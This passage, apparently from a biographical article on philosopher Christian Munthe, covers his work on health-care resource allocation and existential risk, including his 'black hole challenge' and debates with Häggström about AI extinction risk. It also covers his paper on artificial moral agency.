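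The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published five commentaries. Davies (2021), in *Grow the pie, or the resource shuffle*, doubted that the expensive drugs belong with the other cases. In one example, Anushka is the worst off of three patients but would gain only a little from treatment, while Bella and Chun are in less need and would gain more. The health service can afford to treat either Anushka or the other two. Whoever goes untreated will still need treatment next year, so the same cost carries over either way. Davies thought that saving had a similar weakness, because moving money to the next year does not increase what it can buy.

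In *Sustainable healthcare resource allocation, grounding theories and operational principles* (2021), Munthe, Fumagalli and Malmqvist answered that negative dynamics are more than inefficiency because the losses build up and threaten to exhaust a health system. This is a good answer about pollution, where each year's purchases can make drugs work less well for everybody, but Davies had already accepted that case. It is less convincing about expensive drugs, where they would have to show what makes the losses grow, for example that prices keep rising because health services keep paying them.

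Wardrope (2024) argues in *Thinking like a mountain* that the principle is too weak, because saving and insurance rely on money to make up for later damage, and a ruined ecosystem may be irreplaceable. Wardrope would therefore accept sustainability only as a firm limit, set by what the planet's systems can withstand. Such a limit suits climate change better than drug shortages, which are harmful but can usually be put right by a health service.

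### Advice to public bodies

Munthe has practical experience with the problem of expensive drugs. Since 2013 he has belonged to a working group on the orderly introduction of new medicines in Västra Götaland, the region that includes Gothenburg. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, which issues guidance for health care and social services, appointed him to its ethics council in 2021. From 2021 to 2024 he chaired the ethics council of the Joint Programming Initiative on Antimicrobial Resistance, through which countries coordinate their research on resistant microbes.

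Earlier, from 2014 to 2018, he served on the medical ethics delegation of the Swedish Society of Medicine, a joint organisation of the medical specialities. From 2015 to 2018 he was also a deputy member of the Swedish Gene Technology Advisory Board, which advises on the uses of gene technology and the ethical questions they raise. He wrote his Swiss report on precaution and biotechnology during those years.

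Munthe's influence is easiest to trace in a method for assessing treatments, since it is usually hard to tell what difference one member of a council made. The Swedish Agency for Health Technology Assessment and Assessment of Social Services (SBU) reviews the evidence for treatments and social programmes. In 2015 Munthe, Sandman and seven others published SBU's approach to systematically identifying the ethical aspects of health care technologies, so that reviewers would not have to rely on whatever objections occurred to them.

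The framework has nine authors, so it is unclear how much of it is Munthe's, but the University of Gothenburg lists several later SBU projects in which he took part. One was about building ethics into assessments of social work. Others reviewed foster care, support for unaccompanied refugee children and, in 2023, ways of preventing gang crime among young people.

### When people react to the answer

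Advising public bodies also raised a question about philosophical method. *Two Methodological Issues for Practical Ethics*, a lecture given in Stockholm (Munthe, 2019), describes how philosophers usually approach a practical problem. They establish the question and the facts, work out which ethical theories would affect the answer, decide which of those theories are justified, and check whether the answer is useful in practice.

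This can fail because conflicting theories are equally well supported, and a hospital cannot wait for philosophers to agree. It can also fail because people react to the answer. Drug companies may adapt to faster approval in ways that defeat its purpose, and teenagers with diabetes may not follow the plan they agreed to. Philosophers often propose incentives to prevent this, but Munthe objects that people adapt to those too, and that incentives can affect whether a policy is justified.

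Munthe suggests avoiding answers that would require people to adapt in ways that undermine the case for those answers, or that would make non-compliance worse. Where theories conflict, he would look for an answer that all of them support. A wide range of theories may have no such answer, so he considers limiting the range to those that matter in the particular setting.

A difficulty is that this gives power to anyone who can claim that a demand is not feasible. If a company says that it cannot meet a pollution rule and the ethicist weakens the rule, the company has a reason to say the same about the weaker one. Munthe saw that there must be a limit to how far practical obstacles can change what is justified, but in 2019 he did not know what to base it on. He returned to the subject in *Pragmatic Challenges in Practical Ethics* (2023), a chapter in a volume dedicated to three other Swedish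 philosophers.

According to the University of Gothenburg, projects on which Munthe was a principal investigator have received more than 304 million kronor, or over €30 million, in external funding. Much of it went to large projects with several research groups, so the total reflects the size of the programmes he has helped to run more than the cost of his own work. Google Scholar had counted 3,180 citations of his publications by October 2025.

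## From existential risk to artificial intelligence, 2015–2026

Munthe's theory leaves the extra weight given to a possible harm to judgement, which is awkward when the harm could be the end of humanity. By 2015 leading universities had groups researching such dangers, known to their members as existential risks, and many of these researchers wanted society to spend a great deal to prevent them. On 1 February 2015, Munthe asked on his blog, Philosophical Comment, why these researchers were not all attending mass.

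### Pascal's wager

Munthe considered much of the new literature old news. Established ethical theories had long implied that people have reason to prevent the destruction of civilisation. The only special thing he could find was the idea that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies large sacrifices. He reconstructed the argument roughly like this, with migration into space as his example:

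1. Some technology might prevent an existential catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be extremely bad.
3. So if it were otherwise going to happen, preventing it would be extremely good.
4. So it would then be extremely good to have a version of the technology that works.
5. So there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on developing it.

The conclusion does not follow, because nobody has asked how likely the catastrophe is, how likely the technology is to work, or what else the money could fund. People can imagine countless catastrophes and countless technologies to counter them, and money spread over all of them would achieve nothing. Most of it would probably be wasted, when it could have gone to problems with proven remedies, such as global poverty.

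Munthe compared the existential risk argument to the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal thought it rational to bet on God however weak the evidence, because if God exists, believers gain eternal salvation and unbelievers suffer eternal damnation. He advised people who cannot believe at will to take part in religious rituals until belief comes. Munthe argued that anyone impressed by the existential risk argument should, to be consistent, be equally impressed by Pascal's and go to church. The comparison shows that enormous stakes and a bare possibility are not enough to settle what to do, but not that existential risks are imaginary.

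Five days later he welcomed a comment by the Swedish philosopher Karim Jebari, who had used Sven Ove Hansson's work to show that one can take such risks seriously without the simple argument. Munthe agreed and had tried to do the same in his 2011 book, but he added that the conclusions are less obvious without that argument.

The posts led to an invitation from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Munthe spoke on 8 April 2015. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, commented. Munthe's undated slides on the price of precaution have the same title as the talk, so they are very probably from that day.

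In the slides, Munthe uses three main examples. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might advance our understanding of the universe or, according to some warnings, cause an unimaginable disaster. AI might bring better collective decisions and wealth for all, or a machine takeover. Space technology might rescue humanity from a ruined planet, or become an "economic black hole" that uses up every available resource for nothing.

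He also points out that people may need AI and other new technologies to prevent other extreme risks, so halting them could itself impose extreme risk. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to halt AI because of what it might conceivably do. But the argument also rests on a mere possibility, so it is weak against anyone who has real evidence of danger.

### Häggström's three replies

Häggström answered in a section of his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), using the section's title to deny that he is offering a version of Pascal's wager. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe sets out three replies from the book and responds to each.

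Häggström repeated the familiar objection that Pascal's wager cannot show anyone which god to bet on, because religions make incompatible demands. Munthe replied that the existential risk argument has the same problem, because there are so many ways to imagine nature or technology destroying everything. He compared spending everything on the first risk that comes to mind to stepping into the first church one passes and staying there to pray. The parallel is not as close as he suggests, though. Worshipping one god may anger another, whereas a government can watch for asteroids and prepare for pandemics at the same time. It only has to decide how to divide the money, which requires knowing which dangers are more likely.

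Häggström's second reply was that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for damnation. Munthe took this as a proposal to ignore dangers below some threshold of evidence, and repeated his view that such thresholds are arbitrary. Such a threshold also fits badly with the case for urgency, which is that a danger can be too big to dismiss just because it is uncertain. And setting one requires answering the original question of how much time and money we should spend on investigating a danger.

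These are good objections to a threshold, but Häggström does not need one. He could give better-supported dangers more weight without reducing the weight of the others to zero. This works only if the harms are finite, because an infinite harm, such as eternal damnation, outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Human extinction is arguably a finite harm.

*Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a review on the blog Debunking Denialism, is hostile to the whole book. It reports a related reply, that an unknown probability need not be low. The reviewer answers that the probability in Pascal's wager was also unknown, since Pascal thought reason could not decide whether God exists.

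Finally, Häggström said that he wanted only a moderate effort and believed others did too. Munthe was not sure this was true, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called for existential risk to be a global priority. If it is true, they still have to explain why moderation is reasonable when so much is at stake. Lars Bergström (2016), who had been Munthe's main thesis supervisor, noticed the same tension in a review of *Here Be Dragons*. He wrote that Häggström seems to think we should spend almost everything on survival but resists that conclusion.

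One of the book's examples does include a different kind of limit. In it, there is a one-in-a-million risk that a madman in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon, and the US president can remove the risk by killing everyone in the country with nuclear bombs. On Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, the risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives, far more than the population of Germany. According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström would still refuse to drop the bombs, because some acts are wrong whatever the calculation. This principle rules out mass murder but leaves open how much of its budget a government should spend on preventing extinction.

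### The black hole challenge

Munthe posted a manuscript on this problem in October 2016, and *Ethics, Policy & Environment* published the article in 2019. In it, he defines an existential risk as a knowledge gap (a lack of facts relevant to a decision) that includes the possibility of an ultimate harm, meaning the loss of everything, or almost everything, of value. The definition does not mention humanity, and Munthe thought the field too preoccupied with human extinction. In his slides he had listed ways in which the end of humanity might not be so bad, such as peaceful replacement by superintelligent machines with equally valuable qualities.

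Investigations of ordinary dangers eventually stop. Drug regulators set requirements for evidence, and courts have rules of procedure. Nobody can prove that these rules end an inquiry at exactly the right moment, but at some point deciding matters more than becoming more certain. When the danger is an ultimate harm, hardly anything could matter more than being certain. Each further study or safeguard then seems worth the resources it takes, until none are left for anything else. Munthe calls the problem of justifying any limit on these efforts the black hole challenge.

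Suppose a government compares what it spends with the expected loss it prevents. If a disaster would cost €1 trillion, another €1 billion of research is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would cost €1,000 trillion, 0.0001 percentage points is enough. If the loss has no upper bound, any reduction in its probability justifies any sum, so the comparison no longer limits spending. The government could divide its money sensibly among several existential risks, but it would still spend all of it on them. Steel's rule of choosing the cheapest precaution does not solve this, because it does not set the level of precaution.

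Munthe suggests two ways out. The first uses his idea of a "good enough" option. He imagines ten options for a new technology, from using it immediately to never using it, with more and more time and money spent on research in between. If the sixth is good enough, the earlier ones are too careless and the later ones take too much time and money. Researchers should then do the research that the sixth option involves and decide based on what they know, even though they could have learned more.

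This works only if "good enough" has an absolute meaning. Munthe considers defining it as a reasonable compromise between the options in each situation, but if the reason for one option is almost infinitely strong, the compromise would move towards spending everything. He also objected to this definition because every option may be more than good enough if everyone already lives for 300 years, and none may be if the choice is between lives of 30, 40 and 50 years.

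With an absolute standard, he can say that nobody has to close public services, or stop working on clean drinking water and antibiotic resistance, to fund an escape into space that may never be possible. Most people will agree, but he has not said which features make an option good enough. Without that explanation, the first solution does little more than assert that there is a limit.

The second way out starts from how people behave. A security system that demands complicated passwords may be less safe than a simpler one, because users write them down. Rules about existential risk also have to suit human psychology. Munthe mentions that people are reluctant to start vast projects without a clear plan, and that once they have started, they keep finding reasons to continue. In practice, the black hole may put people off doing anything about existential risks, while they spend too much on smaller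 dangers. Fixing end and exit points in advance makes people more likely both to start such projects and to stop them.

He finds this solution slightly more promising because the exit points only have to be reasonably well placed, and so can be somewhat arbitrary. That is an advantage in politics. A space agency could, for example, agree to search for asteroids above a certain size until it has found nearly all of them, and then decide whether to go on. But Munthe has explained only why people need limits, not why a particular limit is high enough. If a small danger remains when the agency reaches its exit point, anyone who accepted the original argument still has the same reason to continue, even though the point was fixed years earlier.

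### When the danger is not remote

Munthe's comparison with Pascal is most convincing for dangers that are merely possible, but many people who worry about AI think its dangers are far more likely than that. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström puts the current risk that AI will wipe out humanity at well into double-digit percentages. In the lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (2025; "AI Is Humanity's Most Fateful Question"), he called AI the largest and most urgent issue of its kind.

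Häggström's argument now depends much less on enormous numbers. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss. He has also come to regard appeals to future generations as an impractical detour when AI might kill people alive today. His main comparison is with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers refuse without needing an argument like Pascal's wager.

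*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are unlikely to apply to risks of one in ten or one in a hundred. They still apply to some arguments. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk to exploit someone who always maximises expected utility, even when the chance of the promised benefit is very low.

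Häggström's percentage is a judgement, and he says there are no reliable estimates of the risk from releasing a new model, so AI still presents a knowledge gap by Munthe's definition. But if the risk could well be 10% or more, the question about attending mass loses most of its force.

The black hole challenge, on the other hand, becomes harder to answer, because a greater chance of catastrophe is a stronger reason to spend on preventing it but sets no limit on that spending. Häggström wants developers to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small, which is close to Munthe's requirement of precaution. Häggström also argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation that will arise when a model is used. If so, developers can never remove all doubt, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough.

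Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his, but says it is far below the current risk. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

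Aaronson would accept a risk as high as 2% because other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Munthe had made a similar point in his slides. But if AI adds a 10% risk of extinction, people are safer with it only if it removes more than 10 percentage points of other risk.

Simon Knutsson, who had written with Munthe about animal sentience, has used Munthe's theory to limit which precautions are acceptable, rather than how much to spend on them. His *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) draws on the theory to compare extinction with the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be ones that do not make vast suffering more likely. For example, a larger population spread through space might be safer from extinction, but more individuals could suffer.

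### Machines and responsibility

Apart from his work on existential risk, Munthe has published little on AI. In 2019 he organised a conference at the University of Gothenburg on the ethical challenges of AI in business, health care and public service. His main contribution is *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), written with his doctoral student Dorna Behdadi. They discuss whether an artificial system could act morally and perhaps be responsible for what it does.

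On what they call the standard view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, for example, holds that an action must come from the agent's own beliefs and desires. In her view, machines have none, so they behave but do not act, even when their behaviour resembles ours. On the functionalist view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, a moral agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change without immediate outside influence, and adapt the way it changes in response to what happens. It does not need an inner life, and some machines could plausibly meet these conditions.

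Behdadi and Munthe think this disagreement matters little in practice. Nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly, and we treat other people as moral agents because of how they behave. If a machine behaved the same way, we would have the same grounds for treating it as if it were an agent, whichever view is correct. They also doubt the common assumption that no machine could be conscious.

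Behdadi and Munthe also question the argument that machines cannot be the source of their actions because somebody designed them. Genes and upbringing shape people too, so a condition strict enough to exclude every machine on this ground would also exclude humans. They add that participants in the debate often mean different things by "moral agency" and keep inventing new terms, such as "quasi-responsibility" and "surrogate agency", so many of their disagreements may not be real.

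They propose asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally presuppose responsibility. The answer would depend on how valuable the machine's task is, what harm the machine could do and how including it would affect people. If a medical system recommended the wrong treatment, for example, a hospital would need to know who has to explain the error, who compensates the patient and who changes the system, but it could settle this without deciding whether the system is conscious.

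Some of the old questions remain, however. Many people think that blame is fair only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and whether a machine can deserve blame depends on what kind of thing it is. Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge part of this difficulty when they discuss "responsibility gaps", where a machine does wrong but neither it nor its makers are to blame. Human designers or users could agree to take responsibility, but if the machine is a moral agent that deserves blame, their agreement cannot take that blame away. To reject that blame, one would need an ethical argument against the idea of desert.

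At one point they suggest a precautionary approach, on which it is better to mistakenly treat some things as moral agents than to exclude real ones. By Munthe's own reasoning, this precaution also has a downside. If people hold a machine responsible when it is only a tool, the company that built it may escape blame.

They leave open what they call the demarcation problem: there may be no criterion that includes all the people who belong in our practices of responsibility and excludes the machines that do not. The problem is familiar from debates about the moral status of animals. Behdadi later studied both animals and AI in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, which Munthe supervised.

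Munthe's other work on digital technology concerns health care. In 2020 he co-wrote, with nine others, ethical guidance on digital contact tracing, in which phones warn people who have been near someone with Covid-19. From 2023 to 2026 he was a principal investigator in a study of an automated self-monitoring system in Swedish health care, paid for by the Västra Götaland region.

His curriculum vitae at the University of Gothenburg lists selected publications up to 2025, and none of the titles after 2020 is about AI. He also stopped writing his blog in 2020. The list does not cover his comments in the press or on social media, so he may have discussed AI there, but it contains no stated position on today's AI systems or on how governments should regulate them.
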